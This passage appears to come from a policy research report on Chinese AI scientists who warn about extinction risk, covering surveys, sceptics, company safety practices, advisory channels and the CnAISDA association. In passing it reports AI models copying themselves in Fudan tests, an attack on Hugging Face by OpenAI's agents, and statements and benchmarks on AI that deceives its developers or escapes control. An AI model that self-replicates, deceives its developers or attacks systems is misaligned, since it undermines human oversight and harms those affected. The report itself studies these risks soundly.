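If the motive were **usefulness to Chinese diplomacy**, the signatories would avoid embarrassing Beijing and emphasise the risks that China prefers to discuss. Xue comes closest to this. On the panel, he raised the inequality between rich and poor countries in access to AI, a favourite subject of Chinese diplomacy. The panel's message also suited Beijing because Sanders was breaking with an American consensus that treats AI as a race between the two countries, as Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported. At the launch of CnAISDA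 in Paris, Xue introduced the association and Yao gave the keynote speech, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, so both were openly representing China.

But extinction is an odd subject to choose for diplomatic reasons. Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre that Fu founded, has published an essay arguing that countries now compete to define AI risk. Its author associates talk of "existential risks" from frontier models with the United States. On that view, Chinese scientists who sign such warnings are adopting a rival's vocabulary. Xue also co-wrote a paper that criticised the plans of China and other governments.

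Diplomacy explains why the state permits the signatures better than it explains why individuals sign. Singer and colleagues attribute Beijing's support for CnAISDA to diplomacy, but they say its experts "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophe. Their study draws on dozens of interviews as well as Chinese documents. If they interviewed the experts themselves, part of the evidence is the experts' own account of their motives.

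### What has signing cost them?

Signing has done the signatories little visible harm in China. Yao received Xi's letter of praise more than a year after the first warnings. Xue and Zeng kept their places on the national expert committee, and Zhang still runs his institute. None of the Chinese signatories is known to have given up a post, whereas Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

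The visible criticism came from Americans after the Sanders panel. *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll's report for the conservative site Daily Wire, described the senator's Chinese guests as closely linked to the Communist Party. Fox News called them "Chinese AI governance officials", and a *Washington Post* editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. These attacks mostly targeted Sanders. They may make other American politicians more reluctant to invite Chinese scientists, but they probably do the scientists no harm in Beijing.

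None of the five is known to have withdrawn a signature or stopped speaking publicly. Zeng may not have signed in Shanghai, but he spoke at length on the Sanders panel the following spring. Xue has become more involved since the first dialogue. Fu appears not to have signed the open letters, which may reflect a former diplomat's caution.

These five were left alone, but that is weak evidence that other Chinese scientists, especially those with fewer connections, could sign safely. Scientists who expected trouble presumably never signed. Logogram points out that shrewd people in China generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with the Party's guidelines, but have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't yet settled on a view.

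Backing a prohibition on superintelligence may soon become riskier for Chinese scientists. When Yao signed in October 2025, no senior Chinese adviser had publicly rejected a slowdown in the terms Gao Wen used in December 2026. If the leadership adopts Gao's position, a scientist who repeats the call for a prohibition will be contradicting the leadership, and his signature will be much stronger evidence of what he believes.

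## How many Chinese researchers and companies share their view?

Most Chinese AI researchers would probably agree that very advanced AI could endanger humanity, but far fewer seem to support slowing its development for that reason. In a 2021 survey, about two-thirds of respondents thought such AI posed an existential risk. In a 2023 survey, only about a quarter of the people who worked on large AI models supported a pause. Both surveys are old and neither used a random sample, so these shares are rough. The views of Chinese companies are harder to determine. A few executives have signed calls for limits, but most companies published little about the extreme risks of their models until the autumn of 2026.

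### Surveys of Chinese researchers

Zeng Yi led both surveys. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the answers of 1,032 people in China to an online questionnaire that ran from May to July 2021. "Strong AI" here means AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence in every respect. About 300 respondents were AI scholars or worked in AI research and development, and 63 held honours such as fellowships of the national societies for AI, computing and automation.

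| Zeng and Sun's question | All respondents who said yes | Those with honours who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does strong AI pose an existential risk to humans? | 68% | 72% |
| Should people develop strong AI? | 77% | 79% |
| Can strong AI live in harmony with humans? | 69% | 69% |

If everyone answered the first two questions, at least 45 percent of respondents saw an existential risk but still wanted strong AI. They mostly mentioned higher productivity as a benefit, and the risk they mentioned most often was AI that people cannot control. Some respondents with honours worried that AI would compete with humans for resources, a fear Zeng later attributed to "many people".

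The 68 percent is not the share of Chinese AI researchers who agree with the signatories. Respondents could answer yes, just as signatories could sign the extinction statement, without a view on how likely the risk was. Zeng's team also spread the questionnaire through its own contacts on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and people who know an AI ethicist are probably more interested in AI's dangers than their colleagues. Respondents who worked in AI were less likely than the others to see a risk, so their share must be below 68 percent. The higher figure for those with honours comes from about 60 people, and the difference is two or three answers.

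Respondents also answered more than a year before ChatGPT was released, when strong AI seemed remote. Their most common prediction for its arrival was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

The second survey was about the pause letter. By 4 April 2023, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance had collected 566 anonymous responses. About 27 percent of respondents supported a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6 percent wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31 percent opposed a pause, and 30 percent thought it wouldn't work.

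People who worked on large models were more hostile to a pause. About 27 percent of them supported one of the two pauses, while 46 percent were opposed. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 70 people, so each could be off by ten points or more even if the sample had been random. Yet 81 percent of them wanted a compulsory "ethics, safety, and governance framework" for every large model that serves the public. This was easy to support because nobody had specified what the framework would require. Still, it suggests that many opponents of the pause objected to stopping work rather than to safety rules.

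Neither survey gives a probability of extinction, but the research group AI Impacts asked for one in its 2023 survey of authors at leading AI conferences around the world. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a median chance of 10 percent that AI would cause human extinction, compared with 5 percent for those from North America and Europe. This is weak evidence about China, because "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many Asian graduates work elsewhere. On a related question, all the regional groups gave a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The Asian graduates were, if anything, more optimistic, giving a 15 percent chance of an "extremely good" outcome, compared with 10 percent for the North Americans.

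By December 2024, researchers' median estimate worldwide of the risk of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had risen to 10 percent, the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers to take part and analysed 1,580 answers, but Portfolio gives no separate figure for China.

Researchers are much less likely to bring up extinction unprompted. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed thousands of written answers, and existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns. Zeng and Sun named the risk in their question, which probably made it more prominent in respondents' minds than usual.

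Younger Chinese elites appear to be less worried than the signatories. Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024 for *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 percent disagreed. The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, according to the version of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website. Four of the five main signatories work at Tsinghua, so they do not seem to have persuaded even their own university's students. But students who ranked nuclear war or climate change first could still consider AI dangerous, and 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it.

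### Senior scientists beyond the best-known names

An "influential minority" of Chinese scholars had expressed concern about existential risk by 2024, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a review of public statements. This minority includes others besides the five main figures. Logogram reports that Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the pause letter. Since 2015 he has written about machines that could surpass the human brain, and he expects AI to be able to do anything humans can in about 2045.

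Huang reaches a different conclusion from the signatories of the superintelligence statement. In 2025 he argued that people should speed up safety work instead of limiting AI's capabilities, though he did not withdraw his support for a pause. His academy has not produced much safety research, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director Zhou Bowen wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, has produced a great deal.

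Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, was worried about losing control of AI before ChatGPT appeared. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks were unreliable and hard to explain. At the time, he dismissed the idea that anyone would use AI to make weapons. He has since said that people will lose control of machines that become more intelligent than humans. Zhang is also chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise such problems.

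Others joined in later. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, first spoke publicly about the safety of frontier AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans can't predict or control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among the more than 100 at the conference, up from 15 the year before.

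Logogram finds some of the scientists' arguments vague. For example, a 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote describes machine consciousness both as something researchers should develop and as a reason AI might escape control. The concern is fairly widespread among senior scientists, but not all of them have worked out its implications.

### What do the sceptics argue?

Some Chinese sceptics think the technology is not good enough to be dangerous. In the 2023 survey, some respondents dismissed large models as "overstated" and the concerns about them as "meaningless", while others called the proposed pause "just a show". Such comments came from people who opposed the pause or thought it would fail, and the researchers didn't report how many wrote them.

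Others think the danger is too distant to matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One, a professor from China, had used the Chinese social network Weibo to raise the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI without human help. He found that people "don't think it's possible". He said Chinese companies didn't think about AI taking over the world and "just want to use AI to make some money". The professor himself, however, expected companies to try to remove humans from AI research.

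Field and colleagues call their evidence on national differences speculative because it comes from very few people. They heard similar scepticism from Germany and the United Kingdom, and found that academics generally doubted explosive progress more than staff at the leading American laboratories. The main divide may therefore be between Silicon Valley and everyone else, and much of the Chinese scepticism may have little to do with nationality.

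There is also a cultural objection. Many people in China find warnings of doomsday remote and distinctly Western, Lily Kuo wrote in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). She imagined Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, imposing an internet blackout and arresting those responsible. China's government could do this more easily than most. But a blackout in China would not stop a system that had copied itself to computers abroad, and some open-weight models could already copy themselves in the Fudan tests.

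Some sceptics suspect American motives. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent Chinese AI researcher, argued in an interview that the race to general-purpose AI was above all "a struggle to control the narrative" (Yuan 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*). He wanted China to try several routes, including modelling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data, instead of following the American focus on huge models. Zhu was talking about the race rather than extinction, but anyone who believes that American companies control the narrative about AI has a reason to distrust their warnings about extinction.

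Chinese officials have gone further and publicly dismissed existential threats as American fearmongering, according to *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026). Their suspicion is understandable, since the American companies calling for a slowdown are ahead and a slowdown could preserve their lead. But a warning can be true even if it benefits the company giving it, and American self-interest doesn't explain why Yao, Zeng or Huang would repeat the warning, since they gain nothing from an American lead.

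### Is extinction risk foreign to Chinese technology culture?

Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology policy, made the most complete case that the signatories are unusual. In his September 2026 *New York Times* essay, *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argued that existential risk is not central to Chinese policymaking "nor a part of Chinese tech culture". China's political leaders and the founders of its AI companies do not talk as Sam Altman did in 2015, when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

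Chan attributes this to different expectations about takeoff, the point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people lose control of the process. American technology leaders think it might be close. Chinese companies are also working on AI that improves itself, but they think takeoff is a long way off because they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, psychological dependence on chatbots and social unrest. In Chan's view, Chinese companies see no crisis coming, so they have no reason to slow down and are trying to catch up instead.

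The professor Field and colleagues interviewed gave a similar account of Chinese companies a year earlier. The 2021 survey is also consistent with this account, since its respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than researchers in foreign surveys did. But Chan's claim about founders is a little too strong. Thorbecke reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said self-improving AI will require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for all the world". The company's chief executive also signed the superintelligence statement.

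Chan's explanation also doesn't fully support his conclusion. Chinese companies might be years from takeoff, but an American system that escaped control could harm China too. Believing that takeoff is far off in China therefore explains why Chinese companies don't want to slow down, but it is a poor reason not to worry about American companies. Chan notes that Chinese state media widely covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and he sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously. If the belief that takeoff is far off depends on a shortage of computing power, it could also change quickly as Chinese models improve.

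Three months before Chan's essay, a WIRED reporter left Beijing with a very different impression. The article, *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*, begins at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's June 2026 conference, where sessions ranged from recursive self-improvement to humanoid robots. The two accounts are compatible, because Chan was writing about political leaders and company founders, while WIRED was writing about experts. The conference was also likely to attract worried people, since several of the academy's leaders have signed calls for limits. Even so, a major Chinese technical conference included self-improving AI in its programme, so the subject is hardly foreign to Chinese researchers.

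### What did sixteen scientific societies agree on?

In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued a joint initiative on AI governance. The societies cover fields such as automation, electronics, computer science and AI, and belong to the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of scientific societies. At least nominally, they represent far more researchers than the signatories of the international statements do.

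The societies mainly stressed that every country should participate equally in AI research and governance, and that no country should dominate the field or restrict others' access, according to CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site that quoted Xinhua. They wrote that they "strictly oppose technological hegemony" as well as academic barriers, exclusive "small circles" and unreasonable monopolies. They also wanted AI to improve human welfare, developers to design and use it safely and responsibly, and the public to better understand its risks. CoinGeek's account doesn't mention extinction.

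The timing partly explains this emphasis on exclusion. A few weeks earlier, the association and several Chinese scientific bodies had boycotted NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, because it refused papers from certain Chinese scholars and barred them from reviewing, citing US sanctions.

The initiative is therefore good evidence of what Chinese scientific bodies can agree to say together, but weak evidence of what their members privately fear. In 2021, most respondents with honours from societies in these fields said that strong AI posed an existential risk. A scientist can believe that and also think American sanctions are the more urgent problem. The five signatories agree with this consensus on equal access, which Xue also defends, but depart from it by calling for limits on what anybody may build.

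### Do Chinese companies behave as if they shared the worry?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed six voluntary safety commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be transparent about their models, and advance research on frontier AI safety. Concordia AI reports that an updated version in July 2025 brought the total to 22 companies, and that the new signatories included the phone makers Honor and Vivo.

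The update covered extreme risks slightly more than the original had. Signatories now promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk situations, but the text did not define those risks. It also dropped the original references to AI agents and robots. A companion website listed 43 practices for carrying out the commitments, which Concordia AI judged too generic to reveal much about any one company. Unlike the "if-then" commitments in *Managing extreme AI risks*, these commitments, as Concordia AI summarises them, don't specify a dangerous ability that would oblige a company to stop.

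Leading American developers had already published policies of this kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* summarises a study by Siddiqui and colleagues, who compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents. They found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice but have not systematically adopted it. The main Chinese exception in 2025 was the framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute rather than a company.

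Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, in which developers published a safety report for only 3.6 percent, or about 31. She doesn't specify whose models they were, although the context suggests they were Chinese. She thinks Chinese companies then became more serious, and gives examples from the autumn of 2026. The table compares her examples with the leaders known to have signed a public call or dialogue statement.

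| Company | Leaders known to have signed | What the company did in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Zhang Peng, Tang Jie | Reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages |
| Tencent | None | Published an 81-page report on Hy4, including independent tests of frontier risks |
| DeepSeek | None | Commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control |
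| Moonshot | None | Reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | None | Added new safeguards to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed |

Signatures are a poor guide to what companies do. Tencent has no known signatories but was the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek, which also has none, paid for an assessment of the danger that the Shanghai statement describes. Executives may avoid signing international statements for political or commercial reasons and still take the risks seriously.

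The companies may also have had other motives. Alibaba may have kept its best version closed to charge for it, and a company that reduces its model's hacking skills may mainly want to avoid trouble with regulators. The record is also short, since the five companies each acted only once, within a few weeks. Tencent's report is the strongest evidence in the table because outsiders did some of the testing and readers can check the results.

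Z.ai is the company whose conduct can best be compared with what its leaders signed, and the two match only partly. It released GLM 5.3 cautiously, but its framework with Concordia AI leaves out loss of control, the main danger described in several statements its leaders had signed.

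## How can a scientist's warning reach Chinese leaders?

A warning usually reaches Chinese leaders through channels that officials control. Officials choose who lectures the Politburo, who sits on expert committees and which reports go up to a minister. Outsiders rarely see the advice. Of the five main signatories, Xue Lan has the best access because he holds official advisory posts. Yao and Zeng rely more on their reputations and on organisations they helped to found. The best known of these, CnAISDA, lets them speak for China abroad but gives them little power at home.

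| Route | Who chooses the expert | Who receives the advice | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session | The Party's central offices | The Politburo | The subject, the lecturer's name and a summary of Xi's remarks |
| Expert committee | A ministry | The ministry | Published guidelines, but not the discussions |
| State Council counsellor | The premier | The cabinet | Very little |
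| Internal report | The author's institution, then the officials who pass it on | Ministers or Party leaders | Usually nothing |
| Seat in the legislature or the national consultative body | Party and state bodies that approve candidates | The ministries that have to reply | Some proposals, often because their authors publicise them |
| Ministry research institute | The ministry that runs it | The ministry | Reports and tests, but not private briefings |
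| Standards committee | The committee and the regulators behind it | Regulators and companies | Drafts and finished standards |
| Private meeting | The officials and the hosts | The officials in the room | A short summary at most |

### Lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo, made up of the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, regularly invites an expert to lecture on one subject. The Party's central offices pick the subject and lecturer and review the text beforehand. After the lecture, Xi gives a speech, and state media publish a summary of it.

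The April 2025 session was only the second on AI. Zheng Nanning gave the lecture, according to Concordia AI. Gao Wen, who told the Hong Kong forum in 2026 that development was paramount, had lectured at the first in 2018. None of the five main signatories gave either lecture.

Three months later, in the Shanghai speech where he warned about AI in charge of its own training, Zheng also argued that companies and countries that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but lose human oversight. Nobody outside the room knows whether he told the Politburo any of this. His public warnings came after the lecture, so they can't be why the Party's offices chose him. His selection shows that someone with these worries had the leaders' attention for one meeting, but not that the leaders heard the worries.

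### Committees and counsellors

The expert committee on AI governance, which Xue heads and Zeng belongs to, advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its members draft texts that the ministry can publish under its own name. The committee's 2021 ethical norms were produced this way and included a requirement that AI always stay under human control. According to Singer and colleagues, this was the first significant appearance of such concerns in Chinese policy. Outsiders can trace an expert's idea into an official document in this case, although the norms were only guidelines.

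Xue can also write to the cabinet as a State Council counsellor, without going through a university or a ministry. Outsiders can't tell what he has sent, so they can't check whether he has passed on the warnings he signed abroad.

His published work shows that he brings ideas home from the dialogues. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, on AI safety as a global public good, a phrase that had appeared in the Oxford statement nine months earlier. Any official who reads the paper gets the dialogues' argument in Chinese, from a government adviser, without an American organiser's name on it.

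### Reports that only officials read

Chinese universities, think tanks and state media also write confidential reports for officials. A researcher drafts a report of a few pages, and the institution decides whether to submit it. Party or government offices then select a few reports for the leaders. If a leader writes an approving comment on a report, ministries have a strong reason to act on it.

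One precedent dates from March 1986, when four senior scientists, including the optics researcher Wang Daheng, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's top leader. They urged him to invest in high technology so that China would not fall behind. Deng approved within days, and the government created the 863 Programme, a national research programme named after the year and month of the letter. But the four scientists were asking for more technology, while a scientist who asks for limits on AI is asking leaders to give something up.

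Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels for policy ideas in China, often as advisers to senior leaders. They add that Xue's institute has made recommendations on domestic AI governance. No confidential report on extreme risks by any of the five is publicly known, but we would expect that whether or not they had written one. Singer and colleagues also point out that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones. A university may therefore not pass on a report that contradicts those priorities.

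### Delegates and learned societies

Members of the National People's Congress, the legislature, and of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body, can submit proposals at their meetings each March. The responsible ministry has to reply but doesn't have to agree. In March 2025, for example, Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi and a delegate to the legislature, called for stronger action against AI that imitates people's faces and voices.

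Fu Ying is the only one of the five whose published profiles mention a seat in either body. Her term ended in 2023, before she signed her first statement in Beijing, so she never held a seat while she had a red-lines text to promote.

Scientists can also reach the consultative body through the China Association for Science and Technology, which has its own group of seats there. In April 2026, 16 of the association's member societies took a more public route by issuing their joint initiative on AI governance. They made security a "baseline requirement" for research, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. Liang Zheng, a vice dean of Xue's institute, told the agency that scientific groups should build consensus, define boundaries and offer solutions. Leaders can easily endorse such a text because it contains no specific requests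 of them.

### Ministry institutes and standards committees

Research institutes that belong to a ministry work with officials regularly, so their experts don't need an invitation to speak to them. The most important for AI is CAICT, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. In February 2026 he attended a meeting of the AI Industry Alliance with a deputy director-general from the ministry. A former vice minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards.

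A week after that meeting, CAICT expanded the safety benchmark it had launched in 2024. The new version covers deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that CAICT has also invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments.

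Two CAICT experts, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, signed the Shanghai statement on deception seven months before the new benchmark came out. They may have brought the subject back to their institute, but CAICT could also have picked it up from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published its own tests for deception in the same month as the statement. Either way, a state institute was testing for deception within a year of scientists discussing it at a private dialogue.

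An institute can also tone a warning down. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI that matches human intelligence, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near future, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That ranking fits the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers that AI is powerful but governable, which the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A minister who reads only the think tank's summary could conclude that the risk is not urgent.

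Standards committees turn general worries into technical requirements. The most relevant is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has not rushed to issue new binding rules since its regulation of generative AI, but keeps its influence through TC260 and its regular updates of the AI Safety Governance Framework.

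TC260 made the safety of AI agents one of six priorities for 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a later report that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The report is mostly about everyday problems such as data leaks and agents that use tools without permission, but it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Regulators can probably use a warning about loss of control most easily in this form, because an inspector can check whether an agent has a working off switch but not whether it will one day threaten humanity. Outsiders can also follow the work, because the committees publish drafts for comment.

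### Private meetings with officials

Scientists from the dialogues have presented their conclusions to Chinese officials at least twice. On the second day of the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they presented their red lines to senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI developer 01.AI, and discussed existential risks with them. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

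That account comes from the organisers, who have an interest in appearing influential and named none of the officials. Officials who agree to meet famous foreign guests are also likely to be polite. Even if they were sincerely enthusiastic, the discussion concentrated on the need for international cooperation, which Beijing already favours, so they could welcome that part and ignore the proposal that companies register their models.

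After the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists again met senior officials, along with executives from Chinese technology companies. They presented their statement on AI that deceives its developers and argued for a globally coordinated response. The organisers again gave no names, and this time they didn't describe the officials' reaction.

There is better evidence for two other meetings that July. Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member, met Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control at both meetings, since he spoke about little else in public that week. But the official summaries don't identify the risks discussed. Chen said Shanghai was pursuing AI development and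 safety together, and Hinton told Long that AI "must remain under human control".

Yao's presence matters more than the summary because it shows that someone who would sign the superintelligence statement three months later could discuss AI safety with one of China's 24 top officials. But the host controlled the guest list and the public record, so outsiders can't tell whether Yao said anything he hadn't already said in public.

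ITU goes further than the organisers, saying that unofficial dialogues, including the Oxford and Beijing meetings, "informed" later official negotiations. That is plausible, since government advisers such as Xue took part in the dialogues, but negotiators can be informed about a proposal and still reject it.

### Where CnAISDA came from

Singer and colleagues call the people behind CnAISDA policy entrepreneurs. A policy entrepreneur is an expert who promotes an idea until officials take it up, usually by connecting it to something the officials already want. These experts wanted China to take catastrophic risks seriously, and the officials wanted a place in international talks about AI.

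Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. China had no equivalent. In June 2024, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and some observers took this as a sign that an institute was coming.

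Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name almost identical to CnAISDA's Chinese name. For months there was no official announcement.

In November 2024 the international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco. China wasn't one of its ten members, though some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an early analysis from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, concludes that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason. China's exclusion gave the policy entrepreneurs an argument that didn't depend on extinction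 risk, because officials who doubted that risk could still dislike being left out.

CnAISDA debuted in Paris on 11 February 2025, during an international AI summit. Xue told the audience that the association would help carry out the government's 2023 initiative on global AI governance, according to an account from his institute, I-AIIG, *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Serving an existing policy makes a new body easier to defend in Beijing.

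### Who belongs to it?

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng works
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

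The coalition spared the government from choosing between rival candidates. CCID was the surprising member, because it works on industrial development in general, including for the military industry, and has done little on AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or argue for development to balance the members who care most about safety.

Tsinghua is at the centre. CnAISDA's address and phone number are at the university, and so are Yao, Xue and Fu. Fu wasn't on the association's website when Singer and colleagues studied it, but she publicised the launch in a newspaper article. In the same article, she defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that publishing ever more powerful models could be catastrophic. Fu granted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. Her position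 also suits Chinese companies, many of which publish their models.

### What CnAISDA can't do

CnAISDA mainly represents China in conversations with other countries. In June 2025, as far as Singer and colleagues could tell, it had no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute had launched with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order.

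CnAISDA doesn't test AI models and appears to have no power to make companies submit them. Its members CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy do test models, but they already did so before joining, and Singer and colleagues found the quality of these tests sometimes unclear. CnAISDA therefore can't tell a minister on its own authority that a particular Chinese model is dangerous.

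It can still circulate strong language. A document from the Paris launch calls for scientific agreement on red lines, ways to curb the spread of dangerous models, and "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning and doesn't mention thresholds. Officials would know from a threshold when to act, so the commitment foreigners read in English is slightly stronger than the one in Chinese.

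The government's role is also unclear. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but no official confirmed this until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng did so in a speech. Huo directs an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the commission might be CnAISDA's sponsor. Huo's speech fits that guess but doesn't prove it, since he could have been confirming support from another department.

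### What has it done since the launch?

At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, CnAISDA ran a three-hour session on development and safety. According to Concordia AI, it was the first of the conference's flagship sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. Huo and Shanghai's executive vice mayor spoke, and the session gave Yao, Hinton and Bengio an official stage. It also launched the updated version of the Chinese companies' safety commitments.

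That autumn, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Singer and his co-authors still found no dedicated staff or budget, and concluded that the association had taken little substantive action on risks that could affect the whole world. They also noted that DeepSeek, which had signed the original commitments, was missing from the second round. Meanwhile, the United States had put the Beijing Academy, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but it gives American researchers a reason to limit contact with the academy.

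In March 2026, experts from CnAISDA and CAICT attended a meeting at Xue's institute with the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. The Forum presented research on how to design an international agreement on extreme AI risks and check compliance with it, according to I-AIIG (2026). Such meetings can bring a foreign proposal to a ministry's research institute without any official having to meet a foreigner.

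On 18 July, during the Shanghai conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening discussion with more than 70 participants. Yao listed three risks from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion", the weakening of people's ability to think. He also presented a Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The foreign guests included science officials from embassies in China, but the account mentions no Chinese government officials. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should play, which was still unsettled 17 months after CnAISDA's launch.

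CnAISDA may also face competition from a world AI cooperation organisation, which the Chinese government proposed in 2025 with headquarters in Shanghai. Geopolitechs predicted that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. In July 2026 CnAISDA still described itself as representing China. Scientists would probably have less influence in the new organisation than in a network they lead, because governments join international organisations through their diplomats.

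### Zeng's institute in Beijing

Zeng also works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which opened in September 2024. The institute is not a member of CnAISDA, although Zeng's other employer, the Institute of Automation, is, and Zeng is one of the association's leading experts. Unlike CnAISDA, the Beijing institute appears to run its own safety tests on Chinese models. It says its job is to link research with industry self-regulation and government guidance and oversight, and it aims to contribute to national AI safety strategies.

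In 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risks, launched AIR Net, an international research network on AI development and governance. Xue is on its advisory board, and CAICT's Wei Kai is an expert member. The network's founding statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), gives researchers a role close to that of a policy entrepreneur. It describes them as "participants in policymaking" with a duty to turn research and public concerns into policy proposals, and says they should identify and report ethical risks early.

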